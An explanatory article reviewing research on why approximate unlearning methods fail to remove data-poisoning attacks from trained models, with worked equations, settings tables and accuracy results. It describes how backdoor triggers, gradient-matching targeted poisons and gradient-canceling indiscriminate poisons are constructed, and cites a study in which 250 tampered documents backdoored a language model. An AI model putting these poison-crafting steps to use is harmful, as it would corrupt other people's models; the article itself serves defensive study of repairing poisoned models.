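# Why approximate unlearning fails to erase data poisoning, even when every poisoned example is known

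## What it means to unlearn a poisoned model

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of some training data from a model that has already been trained. Much of the interest in it comes from privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets people ask a company to delete their data. A model trained on that data may still carry traces of it. The surest remedy is to delete the data and retrain from scratch, but this is slow and expensive for a large model. Researchers have therefore devised less expensive procedures that adjust the existing model. They have also proposed these procedures for other uses, including repairing models that an attacker has corrupted through the training data.

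Data poisoning means altering part of a training set so that the model trained on it misbehaves in a way the attacker chose. *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026) reports a joint study by the Alan Turing Institute, the AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic in which just 250 tampered documents were enough to open a backdoor in a large language model. If the model's owner later finds every tampered example, they can use an unlearning procedure that takes little compute to try to undo the attack. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di et al., 2025) reports that none of eight such procedures, tested on image and text models, undid all the attacks.

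### A poisoned classifier

In experiments by Pawelczyk and colleagues, an image classifier sorts pictures into ten classes such as ship, frog and dog. Its training set holds 50,000 labelled pictures from CIFAR-10, a public collection of small photographs used in much of this research, and an attacker has tampered with 750 of them, or 1.5%. Each training example is a pair (*x*, *y*), where *x* is the picture and *y* its label. The attacker replaces *x* with *x* + Δ(*x*), where Δ(*x*) is a small change to the pixels, and leaves *y* unchanged.

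The effect of those 750 pictures depends on the attacker's aim. In a backdoor attack, the poisoned pictures contain a trigger, such as a white patch in one corner, and the model learns to answer "ship" whenever the patch appears but otherwise behaves normally. Targeted poisoning makes the model misclassify one or a few test pictures that the attacker chose in advance, without adding a trigger to them or altering them in any other way. Indiscriminate poisoning lowers the model's accuracy on all test data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this availability poisoning and notes that ordinary performance monitoring usually catches it because the damage is so large. It describes targeted attacks as notoriously hard to defend against.

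Attackers also differ in what they can alter. A relabelled poison has a false label, as when a picture of a frog with a white patch is labelled "ship". A clean-label poison changes only the picture and keeps the correct label, which suits an attacker who can submit data but can't choose its label. NIST gives the example of malware detection, where anyone can upload a file to a threat-sharing service but antivirus software assigns the label. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples to work, but someone who checks the labels of the 750 pictures by eye will find no errors.

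### Exact and approximate unlearning

The forget set contains the examples whose influence the owner wants to remove, here the 750 poisoned pictures. The other 49,250 pictures are the retain set. The retrained baseline is a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone, and experimenters judge unlearning by how closely the unlearned model matches this baseline. The baseline's training data does not include clean versions of the 750 pictures, so it is slightly smaller than that of a classifier that was never attacked.

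"Closely" needs some care, because training is partly random. The initial weights and the order of the examples vary from run to run, so two models trained on identical data will differ a little. The comparison therefore has to be between distributions of models. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, a report on the first unlearning competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, put it this way. Let *D* be the training set, *S* the forget set, *A* the training algorithm and *U* the unlearning algorithm, which takes the trained model *A*(*D*) and returns a modified one. Then *U* achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set *R* of possible models,

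$$\Pr[A(D\setminus S)\in R]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U(A(D),S,D)\in R]+\delta$$

and the same inequality holds with the two probabilities swapped. When ε and δ are both tiny, no test, however much computing power it uses, can reliably tell an unlearned model from a retrained one.

Unlearning is exact when both numbers are zero. For deep neural networks, the only known way to achieve this is to retrain all or part of the model. For partial retraining, the owner splits the training data into shards and trains a separate sub-model on each. When a deletion request arrives, the owner retrains only the sub-models whose shards contain deleted data. This saves a lot of computation when the forget set is small and concentrated in a few shards, but it saves none in the running example if the attacker chose the pictures at random. With ten shards, each would hold about 75 poisons, so the owner would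 have to retrain all ten sub-models.

Approximate unlearning takes less compute than retraining from scratch. It starts from the poisoned model and changes it, for instance by training it further on the retain set, reversing what it learned from the forget set, or damping selected weights. For most methods used on deep networks, nobody can calculate ε and δ in advance, so researchers have to test by experiment whether a method works.

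### Full and partial identification

Under full identification, the forget set contains every poisoned example, so the retain set is clean. The retrained baseline is the right standard because the attack had no influence on it. If an unlearned classifier still labels patched pictures "ship" far more often than the baseline does, the behaviour must have survived from the original poisoned model, since nothing in the retain set would produce it. The unlearning method has then failed, and the failure is not due to missing information.

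Now suppose the owner finds only 500 of the 750 poisons. The other 250 stay in the retain set, so training on it still links a white patch to the label "ship". Retraining from scratch may well rebuild the backdoor, and if it does, an unlearning method that imitates retraining perfectly will rebuild it too. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) studied this harder case. With a patch backdoor in 1% of the training pictures, it found that retraining brought no improvement when developers knew of fewer than 80% of the poisons. An unlearning method can do better than retraining here. *Potion* (2024) reports that its technique healed 93.72% of the poison when only part of it was known, against 40.68% for full retraining.

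Partial identification is the more realistic situation, since developers who discover tampering in a web-scale dataset will rarely find all of it. But it combines the computational problem of getting the effect of retraining without the computation it requires with the statistical problem of inferring the nature of the whole attack from a sample. When every poisoned example is known, only the computational problem remains. Unlearning methods were designed to solve that problem, so failing at it counts heavily against them.

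### The test

Pawelczyk and colleagues describe a procedure in four steps. On the running example, with a backdoor, it goes as follows.

1. Poison 750 of the 50,000 training pictures.
2. Train the classifier on the whole set and measure the attack, by counting the share of patched test pictures that the model calls "ship". This share is the attack success rate.
3. Run the unlearning method with all 750 poisons, and nothing else, as the forget set.
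4. Measure the attack again.

The experimenters also need the retrained baseline to interpret the second measurement. Even a clean classifier will misclassify a few patched frogs as ships for reasons unrelated to the attack. The target in step 4 is therefore the baseline's rate, which may be slightly above zero.

Poisoned examples test unlearning better than ordinary data does. If an owner deletes 750 unremarkable pictures out of 50,000, the retrained model behaves almost exactly like the original, so a method that did nothing could pass unless the auditor used a much more sensitive test, such as membership inference, which guesses from a model's behaviour whether an example was in its training data. A successful poisoning attack has a large effect that is easy to measure. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning" for language models, adds that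 poison induces a behaviour rather than the recital of a text, so a model does not pass merely because it has stopped reproducing the deleted examples.

If a backdoor survives unlearning, some influence of the forget set remains, but its disappearance proves only that this one effect is gone. The same method may do badly against a different poison.

Every result has to include both the remaining effect of the attack and the accuracy on clean data, because either can mislead on its own. Suppose a backdoor worked on 95% of patched pictures before unlearning and works on 10% afterwards. Unlearning may have removed the backdoor, or it may have damaged the model so badly that it guesses at random among ten classes and labels 10% of the patched pictures "ship" by chance. In the second case, accuracy on clean pictures would also be about 10%. For indiscriminate poisoning, the two measurements are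 the same, because the attack's effect is lost accuracy. Stopping the attack also doesn't always restore the right answer, since a model that no longer labels a patched frog as a ship may label it as a truck. Goel and colleagues check for this by measuring accuracy on the affected inputs.

Pawelczyk and colleagues explain that the loss on the forget set, which measures how far a model's predictions are from the recorded labels, does not by itself show whether the model has unlearned those examples. The loss to expect from a model retrained without the forget set depends on what the set contains. If it is a whole class, the retrained model should fail on it. If it is a few random clean pictures, the retrained model should do about as well on them as the original did, because it has learned from thousands of similar ones. If it consists of pictures that the original model already got wrong,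 the retrained model's loss can't be predicted.

Loss on poisoned examples is ambiguous in the same way. If the poison is relabelled, like the patched frog labelled "ship", the retrained baseline will probably predict "frog". Its loss against the false label will then be high, so good unlearning should also produce high loss. If the poison is clean-label, like a subtly altered frog still labelled "frog", the baseline will probably predict "frog" again, and its loss will be low. An unlearned model with high loss on that picture has moved away from the baseline, and it may have been damaged while the attack remains fully intact.

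### The compute budget

With unlimited time, any owner could retrain the model. Approximate unlearning is worth having only if it takes much less computation than retraining, so experimenters cap the training a method may use at a share of the original training. Pawelczyk and colleagues allowed up to 10%, a common choice, and also tried 4%, 6% and 8%. Their image classifier trained for 100 epochs (passes through the training data), so each unlearning method had at most 10. For the NeurIPS competition, Triantafillou and colleagues set a looser limit of roughly 20% of the time that retraining would take.

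Pawelczyk and colleagues consider the 10% cap generous, since a tenth of the cost of training a large language model is still a great deal of money. The cap means their experiment can't rule out that a method that fails within 10% might succeed with 50%. At 50%, however, the owner would be paying half the cost of retraining, which is known to work, for a method that may not work.

### Where the evidence comes from

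There appears to be no public record of anyone repairing a deployed system by unlearning a poison they had identified. NIST lists three real poisonings and describes no use of unlearning in any of them. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's Tay chatbot in less than a day, and it went offline. Attackers ran campaigns that sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. A batch of near-identical ransomware samples caused the VirusTotal malware service to misclassify that ransomware family.

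The evidence therefore comes from researchers who poison their own models. The most demanding experiments use optimised poisons, where the attacker computes the pixel changes that will do the most harm. Unlearning has worked much better on benchmarks with simpler corruptions, such as swapped labels or a pasted patch. In *MUBox* (2025), which also assumes that the owner has identified the poisoned data, all but five of the methods neutralised the backdoor and kept accuracy high. Any explanation of why unlearning fails has to account for those successes too. Other researchers poison or corrupt the text from which language models learn, and auditors search for traces of deleted data in models that seem to have recovered. Theorists try to explain why a poison should be harder to remove than ordinary data, though much of their work is on models far simpler than the ones in use.

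## How the tested unlearning methods work

The classifier in the running example, ResNet-18, is a network with about 11 million adjustable numbers, called weights. At each step of training, the program takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which changing the weights would raise the loss fastest) and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction. The learning rate sets the size of the step. Seven of the eight methods that Pawelczyk and colleagues tested train the poisoned model further with similar steps. They differ mainly in which weights they change, which examples they use to compute the gradient, and whether they lower or raise the loss. The eighth rescales some weights directly, without training.

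Below, θ stands for the weights, and *L*<sub>retain</sub>(θ) and *L*<sub>forget</sub>(θ) stand for the average loss on the retain set and the forget set, respectively. The letters α and β stand for different settings in different methods.

### Training on the retain set

Gradient descent (GD) continues ordinary training without the poisoned examples:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{retain}}(\theta_t)$$

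Here η is the learning rate, and the updates start from the poisoned model. Pawelczyk and colleagues credit the method to Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2021), who proved guarantees for some simple non-convex models and for convex models, where every low point of the loss is equally good. The reasoning is that deleting a few examples hardly moves the best-fitting weights, so a short run of further training should reach the new optimum.

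In a deep network, this works only if training on the clean data moves the weights away from what they learned from the poison, which may not happen. A backdoored classifier already labels ordinary frogs and ships correctly, so its loss on the retain set is low and the gradient is small. No clean picture contains the white patch, so none contradicts the rule that a patch means "ship". A deep network's loss also has many low points, and descent can settle in one where the backdoor is intact. The method can therefore do almost nothing while accuracy on clean pictures looks perfect.

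Noisy gradient descent (NGD) adds a random number to each component of the gradient:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\bigl(\nabla L_{\text{retain}}(\theta_t)+\xi_t\bigr),\qquad \xi_t\sim N(0,\sigma^2)$$

Noisy gradient descent, for which Pawelczyk and colleagues cite Chourasia and Shah (2023) and Chien and colleagues (2025), adds random noise to each step of gradient descent on the clean data. The noise should blur whatever the weights still carry from the deleted examples, while descent on clean data repairs the damage. For the result to match the retrained model, the noise has to be strong enough to hide the difference between a poisoned start and a clean one, but weak enough that the clean data can restore accuracy afterwards. With too little noise, the method is just plain gradient descent. Pawelczyk and colleagues set σ² to 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁶. At their learning rate of 0.001, the noise in one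 step moves a weight by about a millionth at most. However, it reaches every weight at every step, and noisy descent did remove more of one kind of poison than plain descent.

Two other methods change only the last layers of the network. In an image classifier, earlier layers extract features from the picture, and the last layers turn those features into a label. *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* (2022) proposed both as baselines for later research.

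- **EUk**, short for exact unlearning of the last *k* layers, freezes the earlier layers, resets the last *k* and trains those from scratch on the retain set.
- **CFk**, short for catastrophically forgetting the last *k* layers, freezes the same layers but continues training the last *k* from their current values. The name refers to the tendency of neural networks to lose what they learned from old examples when they go on training without them.

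CFk needs far fewer epochs because it doesn't start over. In both methods a larger *k* buys more forgetting at a higher cost.

EUk matches the retrained model only if the poison did not change the frozen layers, so it is "exact" at most for the layers it retrains. If the attack altered an early layer so that a patched frog produces the same features as a ship, new final layers trained on those features will probably classify the frog as a ship. CFk shares this weakness and also has that of gradient descent, because its final layers start at their poisoned values and training on the clean data may change them little. Pawelczyk and colleagues set *k* to 3, which leaves most of an 18-layer network frozen.

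### Reversing the training on the forget set

Gradient ascent (GA) uses only the poisoned examples and flips the sign of the update:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{forget}}(\theta_t)$$

Each step of gradient ascent makes the model worse at predicting the labels of the poisoned pictures. Pawelczyk and colleagues trace the idea to Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2021), whose version stored every update during the original training and later subtracted those that had involved the forget set. This takes a lot of storage and works badly when the poisons are scattered. If 750 poisons are randomly scattered among 50,000 pictures and each batch holds 128, about 86% of the batches contain at least one poison, so subtracting those updates would undo most of the training. Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, add that the result can be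 a poor approximation of a model that never made those updates, particularly after a long sequence of them. Jang and colleagues (2022) proposed the version that Pawelczyk and colleagues used, which stores no updates and instead increases the finished model's loss on the forget set.

Ascent would reach the retrained model only if following the poisons' gradient uphill from the final weights could reverse their influence, and if somebody stopped it at the right moment. The method has no natural stopping point because the usual classification loss has no upper limit. That loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model assigns to the recorded label, and it keeps growing as *p* shrinks towards zero. The retrained model's loss on the poisoned pictures could serve as a target, but an owner can't find it without retraining. Ascent also never uses the retain set, so nothing protects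 accuracy on clean data.

Gradient ascent may move the model in the wrong direction when the poison is clean-label, because it pushes the model away from labels that a model retrained without the poison would probably still predict.

### Combining the two sets

NegGrad+ descends on the clean data and ascends on the poison at the same time. Kurmanji and colleagues introduced it as a stronger version of an earlier baseline that trained on the forget set alone. It minimises

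$$\beta\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)-(1-\beta)\,L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)$$

with β between 0 and 1. The first term repairs what the second breaks. To reach the retrained model, the two would have to balance just where the poison's effect disappears, and no formula gives the β that achieves this. Kurmanji and colleagues found theirs by trial, settling on 0.95 for small datasets and 0.9999 for larger ones, and they warn that small values soon make the training explode.

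Pawelczyk and colleagues ran NegGrad+ with β = 0.999, which gives the loss on the poisoned examples a weight of 0.001. That is about a fifteenth of their weight in the original training, where those 750 pictures supplied 1.5% of the average loss. With this setting, NegGrad+ pushes only weakly against the poison and is close to ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set. Kurmanji and colleagues used a similarly low weight when they set β to 0.9999 to forget 100 pictures out of 40,000, which gave those pictures a twenty-fifth of their original weight.

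NegGrad+ does not always behave like fine-tuning, however. Against indiscriminate poisoning, it reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance, while gradient descent recovered most of the lost accuracy. The attacker in that experiment could change pixels without limit, and such distorted images may produce gradients large enough to affect the model even at a weight of 0.001.

SCRUB, the main proposal of Kurmanji and colleagues, uses two copies of the poisoned model. The teacher stays fixed. The student starts out identical and then changes. For a picture *x*, let *d*(*x*) be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's predicted probabilities and the student's, which is zero when they agree exactly and grows as they part. The student's training minimises

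$$\alpha\,\underset{\text{retain}}{\text{mean}}\,d(x)\;+\;\gamma\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)\;-\;\underset{\text{forget}}{\text{mean}}\,d(x)$$

The first term keeps the student close to the teacher on clean pictures, the second keeps it accurate on them, and the third pushes it away from the teacher on poisoned ones. Kurmanji and colleagues found that the loss oscillated when they optimised all three terms together. They therefore alternated between an epoch on the forget set, to increase the distance from the teacher, and an epoch on the retain set, to repair the damage. In some experiments they added more retain-set epochs at the end. They used 2 to 10 forget-set epochs and 3 to 10 retain-set epochs, depending on the experiment.

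SCRUB can reach the retrained model only if that model matches the poisoned one on clean pictures and differs from it on the poisoned pictures. The first condition roughly holds for backdoors and targeted poisoning, which leave behaviour on ordinary pictures largely unchanged. The second usually holds for relabelled poisons but not for clean-label ones, where the retrained and poisoned models usually give similar outputs, so moving away from one also means moving away from the other.

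SCRUB did well on corruption that meets both conditions. Kurmanji and colleagues swapped the labels of 100 training pictures between two classes in a small five-class dataset and put exactly those in the forget set. This is equivalent to poisoning by relabelling when every poisoned example is known. Before unlearning, a ResNet confused the two classes on an average of 92 test pictures. After SCRUB, the average was 19.7, compared with 18.3 for a retrained model and 69 for NegGrad+.

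Since *d*(*x*) has no upper limit either, SCRUB shares the stopping problem of gradient ascent. Kurmanji and colleagues offer an optional remedy called rewinding. The owner saves the student after every epoch and measures the final student's error on held-out pictures of the same kind as the forget set. The owner then goes back to the saved student whose error on the forget set is closest to that figure. Pawelczyk and colleagues describe SCRUB without rewinding.

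### Shrinking selected weights

Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023) introduced Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*. The method builds on evidence that large networks memorise individual training examples and that weights in later layers specialise in particular features. If some weights matter a great deal to the forget set and little to other data, shrinking them should remove what the network memorised from the forget set while preserving what it learned from the other data.

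SSD measures how much a weight matters by its Fisher information *F*. This is the average, over a set of examples, of the squared gradient of the model's log-probability with respect to that weight. A large value means that a small change in the weight would alter the predictions on those examples a lot. The owner computes it for every weight *i*, once over the whole training set and once over the forget set, and then applies this rule:

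$$\theta_i\;\leftarrow\;\begin{cases}\min\!\left(\lambda\,\dfrac{F_i^{\text{all}}}{F_i^{\text{forget}}},\,1\right)\theta_i & \text{if } F_i^{\text{forget}}>\alpha\,F_i^{\text{all}}\\[2ex]\theta_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The setting α determines which weights to dampen, and λ determines how strongly. Comparing against the whole training set instead of the retain set lets the owner calculate *F*<sup>all</sup> once, store it and discard the data. The two comparisons give nearly the same result when the forget set is small.

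This example uses two weights with invented values and sets α = 10 and λ = 1, as Foster and colleagues did for ResNet-18 on CIFAR images.

| | Weight A | Weight B |
|---|---|---|
| Value before | 0.40 | −0.30 |
| *F* over all training data | 0.002 | 0.010 |
| *F* over the forget set | 0.050 | 0.060 |
| Ratio of forget set to all data | 25 | 6 |
| Ratio above α = 10? | yes | no |
| Multiplier | 0.002 / 0.050 = 0.04 | none |
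| Value after | 0.016 | −0.30 |

Weight B matters more to the poisoned pictures than weight A does, but SSD doesn't change it because it also matters to the clean ones. Foster and colleagues chose gradual dampening because setting every selected weight to zero would treat borderline cases like extreme ones. The cutoff is still abrupt with these settings, since a weight with a ratio of 9.9 keeps its full value while one with a ratio of 10.1 loses about 90% of it.

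SSD matches the retrained model only if the poison's effect sits in weights that do little else, and if those weights would have been close to zero without the poison. Foster and colleagues changed just 1.7% of the weights to make a classifier forget the "rocket" class of CIFAR-100, a 100-class collection of photographs. That result is consistent with the first condition when the data to forget is a whole class. But a clean-label poison looks almost exactly like the clean pictures around it, so the network may process both with the same weights. SSD can then leave the poison in place or damage weights that clean pictures need, and it has no repair step to restore accuracy. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that SSD has no guarantee and that badly chosen settings can degrade the model, especially over repeated requests.

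### The settings, and what better tuning might change

Pawelczyk and colleagues list these settings:

| Method | Settings |
|---|---|
| GD | learning rate 0.001, momentum 0.9, weight decay 0.0005 |
| NGD | as GD, with noise variance 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁶ |
| EUk and CFk | *k* = 3, learning rates 10⁻³, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵ |
| GA | similar to GD, but learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| NegGrad+ | β = 0.999, otherwise similar to GD and GA |
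| SCRUB | α = 0.999, β = 0.001, γ = 0.99 |
| SSD | a range of values, with none that removed the poison |

Some of these settings are hard to interpret. Kurmanji and colleagues define SCRUB with only an α and a γ. Pawelczyk and colleagues also list a β, but the objective they print contains none of the three. If β multiplies the forget-set term, their SCRUB pushed the model away from the teacher with a thousandth of the original strength and, like their NegGrad+, mostly trained on clean data. Pawelczyk and colleagues also don't report how many epochs they spent pushing the model away and how many repairing it, which Kurmanji and colleagues adjusted for each experiment. The NegGrad+ entry is ambiguous too, since the learning rates for GD and GA differ by a factor of at least 100.

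Another doubt is that the learning rates for gradient descent may have been too low. In the indiscriminate-poisoning experiments, Pawelczyk and colleagues searched between 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻⁵ and reported the best accuracy. The top of that range is a twentieth of the 0.001 they list for gradient descent, and Kurmanji and colleagues fine-tuned at 0.01. Over a fixed number of epochs, a lower rate generally changes the weights less, so a higher one might have removed more of the attack, though it might also have harmed the model. When Foster and colleagues fine-tuned a CIFAR-100 classifier on the retain set for five epochs, its accuracy on that data fell from 76% to 64%.

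For SSD, Pawelczyk and colleagues plot results for α between 0 and 0.10, whereas Foster and colleagues searched from 0.1 to 100 and chose values between 5 and 50. According to the plot's caption, raising the plotted value dampens more weights, but in the formula a higher α selects fewer. With λ = 1, every α in the plotted range would also give the same model, because the multiplier stays at 1 for any weight whose ratio is below 1. Plotting 1/α would remove the conflict and put the usual value of 10 at the right-hand end, but Pawelczyk and colleagues don't say that they did this. The SSD result is weaker evidence than it appears until someone repeats the sweep and states both α and λ.

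Better tuning would probably matter most for NegGrad+ and SCRUB, whose forget-set terms may have been too weak to have much effect. Stronger terms could help against relabelled poisons, but could just do more damage against clean-label ones. GD and CFk have fewer settings to adjust, and a higher learning rate helps them only if training on clean data counteracts the attack at all. A larger *k* would bring EUk closer to retraining, but the compute it needs would also approach that of retraining.

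Researchers could also try two methods outside these eight, both covered in *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?* (2025). L1-sparsity unlearning trains on the retain set with a penalty that drives many weights to zero. SalUn gives the forget set random labels and fine-tunes only the weights it identifies as most important.

Tuning would be harder for owners than for experimenters, because owners have no retrained baseline to compare with. An owner who knows a backdoor's trigger can measure the attack success rate after each trial, but after targeted poisoning, the owner may not know which pictures the attacker targeted. Trials also cost money, and ten that each use the full 10% budget cost as much as a complete retraining.

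## Image classifiers attacked with optimised poisons

Pawelczyk and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 classifier with optimised poisons, using gradient matching for a targeted attack and gradient canceling for an indiscriminate one. No unlearning method matched retraining against both attacks within the compute budget. Most methods left the targeted attack in place, but plain gradient descent undid most of the indiscriminate one.

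### How gradient matching works

Suppose an attacker wants the classifier to call one particular photograph of a frog a ship. The simplest way would be to add that photograph to the training set with the label "ship", but a clean-label attacker can only use correctly labelled pictures. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) showed how to get a similar effect with such pictures.

Each training step moves the weights against the gradient of the loss, so two pictures with the same gradient have the same effect on that step. The attacker therefore alters some real ship pictures until their combined gradient points the same way as the gradient of the falsely labelled frog. Let *L*<sub>adv</sub>(θ) be the model's loss on the frog when "ship" counts as the right answer, and let Δ<sub>*i*</sub> be the pixel changes to the *i*-th poisoned picture. The attacker minimises

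$$B(\Delta)=1-\cos\Bigl(\nabla L_{\text{adv}}(\theta),\ \sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla L(x_i+\Delta_i,\,y_i;\,\theta)\Bigr)$$

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. *B* is 0 when they point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. Geiping and colleagues match only the direction because the size of gradients varies dramatically during training.

The attack takes four steps.

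1. Train a classifier on clean data and fix its weights θ.
2. Choose *P* training pictures that already have the label the attacker wants, here ships.
3. Start from random pixel changes and adjust them repeatedly to reduce *B*, cutting back any change that exceeds a set limit.
4. Repeat from other random starts and keep the poisons with the lowest *B*.

Geiping and colleagues optimised their poisons using 250 adjustments and eight starts. On CIFAR-10, they usually let each colour value change by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, so an altered photo of a ship still looks like a ship.

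The victim trains a new model from different random weights, so the gradients have to stay aligned at weights that the attacker never saw. Geiping and colleagues proved that a training step lowers *L*<sub>adv</sub> if the gradients are aligned and the step is small enough. If the alignment also stays above some positive minimum, training converges to a stationary point of *L*<sub>adv</sub>, where its gradient is zero. The proof assumes this alignment, which the attacker arranged at only one setting of the weights. But when they measured the alignment in a ResNet-18, it stayed positive throughout training on the poisoned data.

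In a model trained on clean data, the alignment turned negative after an early phase, so ordinary training worked against the mistake. Further training on the retain set may still fail to remove the attack, because by then the gradients from clean pictures could be too small to change the model's answer on the frog.

### The targeted attack after unlearning

Pawelczyk and colleagues altered 750 pictures from one class, changing each pixel value by at most 16, and trained a ResNet-18 on the poisoned dataset. The attack succeeds if the model gives the chosen test picture the attacker's label.

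The attack failed on 71.2% of the 100 target pictures before any unlearning. (The percentage isn't a whole number, presumably because it is an average over several trained models.) Those targets provide no evidence about unlearning, since there was no effect to remove.

A success rate of 28.8% is low for this attack. Geiping and colleagues reached 91.25% on the same kind of network and dataset, with the same pixel limit and a poison budget of 1% instead of 1.5%. Data augmentation, which randomly shifts, crops and flips pictures during training, may help explain the difference. When the victim augmented the data, Geiping and colleagues' attack succeeded only 32.5% of the time if the attacker had made no allowance for it, and 91.25% if the attacker applied similar random changes while computing the poisons. The attack procedure that Pawelczyk and colleagues list has no augmentation step, which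 would fit their low rate, though they don't establish the cause.

The evidence therefore rests on about 29 targets, so a measured success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, and only large differences between methods can be detected. Including only targets on which the attack worked also makes unlearning look better than it is. The poisoned model may have misclassified some of them by a narrow margin, in which case almost any change to its weights could correct the answer. Because this bias favours unlearning, it can't explain why the attack survived.

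Gradient descent, CFk and EUk typically kept the classifier's accuracy but reduced the attack's effect little or not at all. NegGrad+ never came close to removing it, and Pawelczyk and colleagues write that SCRUB "completely fails" against targeted poisoning. They show the success rates as bars without printed values, so the methods can't be ranked exactly.

Noisy gradient descent did not remove the poison either. Much stronger noise might, but it would probably make the model much less accurate. Geiping and colleagues tested differentially private training, which adds noise to the gradients from the start to limit any single example's influence. Bringing the attack's success rate below 15% lowered accuracy on clean pictures by more than 20 percentage points. They trained new models rather than repairing poisoned ones, so the result is only a rough guide to how much noisy unlearning would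 reduce accuracy.

The evidence on SSD is more limited. Pawelczyk and colleagues report that it failed against their attacks, but their detailed plot for the image classifier covers only images poisoned with random noise.

Only gradient ascent clearly weakened the targeted attack, and it reduced accuracy by well over 10 percentage points. Pawelczyk and colleagues describe the result inconsistently, writing in one passage that ascent succeeds in removing the targeted poison from ResNet-18 and in another that it is "somewhat effective". Even a large fall in attack success would be hard to interpret, because a damaged classifier may only have replaced one wrong label with another.

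Unlearning may also have run for more than the stated 10% of the original training. The main description gives 100 epochs for the original training, but the appendix on the targeted attack gives 40. If 40 is right, 10 epochs of unlearning amounted to 25% of the original training, and the failures are more serious than they first appear.

### How gradient canceling works

Gradient canceling, which Pawelczyk and colleagues take from Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), starts from a bad model that the attacker wants the victim to end up with.

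The attacker starts with a well-trained classifier and uses a procedure called GradPC to search the nearby weights for those with the lowest test accuracy, called θ<sub>low</sub>. Pawelczyk and colleagues limited the search to weights within a distance of 1 from the clean model, where distance is the square root of the summed squared changes to all the weights.

Normally, training would not stay at θ<sub>low</sub>. The clean pictures have a high loss there, and their gradient would move the weights towards something better. The attacker alters the poisons so that their gradient cancels this one:

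$$\min_{\Delta}\ \tfrac12\,\bigl\|\,G_{\text{clean}}(\theta_{\text{low}})+G_{\text{poison}}(\theta_{\text{low}},\Delta)\,\bigr\|^2$$

The two terms are the contributions of the clean and the poisoned pictures to the training gradient. If they sum to zero, θ<sub>low</sub> is a stationary point, so the training gradient does not move a model away from it. But a run that starts from random weights may never reach that point, so measuring the attack's actual strength requires training a model on the poisoned data.

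With 750 poisons and 49,250 clean pictures, the average poison gradient must be about 66 times as large as the average clean one for the two sides to balance. Such gradients are difficult to produce with small pixel changes, so Pawelczyk and colleagues removed the limit on the size of the changes. They concede that such attacks "may not be realistic". Someone looking through the training set might well notice the altered pictures.

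At θ<sub>low</sub>, the clean pictures produce a large gradient, which these poisons balance. Deleting the poisons leaves that gradient unopposed, so gradient descent is more likely to work here than against the targeted attack, where the model already does well on the clean pictures.

### Accuracy after the indiscriminate attack

Pawelczyk and colleagues trained a classifier with 750 of these poisons, and its test accuracy was 81.67%. The table below shows its accuracy in percent after different amounts of unlearning. The retraining column gives the clean result they used for comparison.

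| Epochs | Retraining | GD | SCRUB | CFk | EUk | GA and NegGrad+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.04 | 83.67 | 83.72 | 68.09 | 29.31 | 10 |
| 4 | 88.23 | 85.86 | 85.31 | 69.39 | 39.81 | 10 |
| 6 | 88.79 | 86.81 | 85.39 | 70.27 | 43.51 | 10 |
| 8 | 89.14 | 87.31 | 85.46 | 70.77 | 47.27 | 10 |
| 10 | 89.24 | 87.71 | 85.48 | 71.20 | 49.9 | 10 |

The attack cost the classifier 7.57 percentage points compared with the best retrained model, or 757 of the 10,000 test pictures. The share of this loss that a method recovered is

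$$\frac{\text{accuracy after unlearning}-\text{poisoned accuracy}}{\text{retrained accuracy}-\text{poisoned accuracy}}$$

After ten epochs, gradient descent had recovered (87.71 − 81.67) / 7.57, or about 80%, and SCRUB about 50%. In a separate experiment with 750 noise-poisoned pictures, the retrained classifier reached 89.9%, and using that figure as the baseline lowers the shares to about 73% and 46%.

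SCRUB partly succeeds against indiscriminate poisoning, since it recovered half of the lost accuracy. This conflicts with the statement that it completely fails against both indiscriminate and targeted poisoning, but agrees with what Pawelczyk and colleagues write elsewhere, that gradient descent and SCRUB both improve the model. Their wider claim still holds, because both methods remain below the retrained model at every budget in the table.

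SCRUB and gradient descent were level after two epochs, but SCRUB gained almost nothing after the fourth. This may be because its objective keeps the student model close to the teacher. The attacker has damaged the teacher's performance on ordinary pictures, so staying close to it preserves some of the damage. Gradient descent doesn't have this constraint, and it still gained 0.4 points between the eighth and tenth epochs.

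Pawelczyk and colleagues repeated the test with 1,000 and 1,250 poisons. After eight epochs, the accuracies were:

| Poisons | GD | SCRUB | CFk | EUk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 87.31 | 85.46 | 70.77 | 47.27 |
| 1,000 | 87.27 | 85.57 | 72.33 | 48.02 |
| 1,250 | 86.45 | 84.17 | 63.30 | 40.84 |

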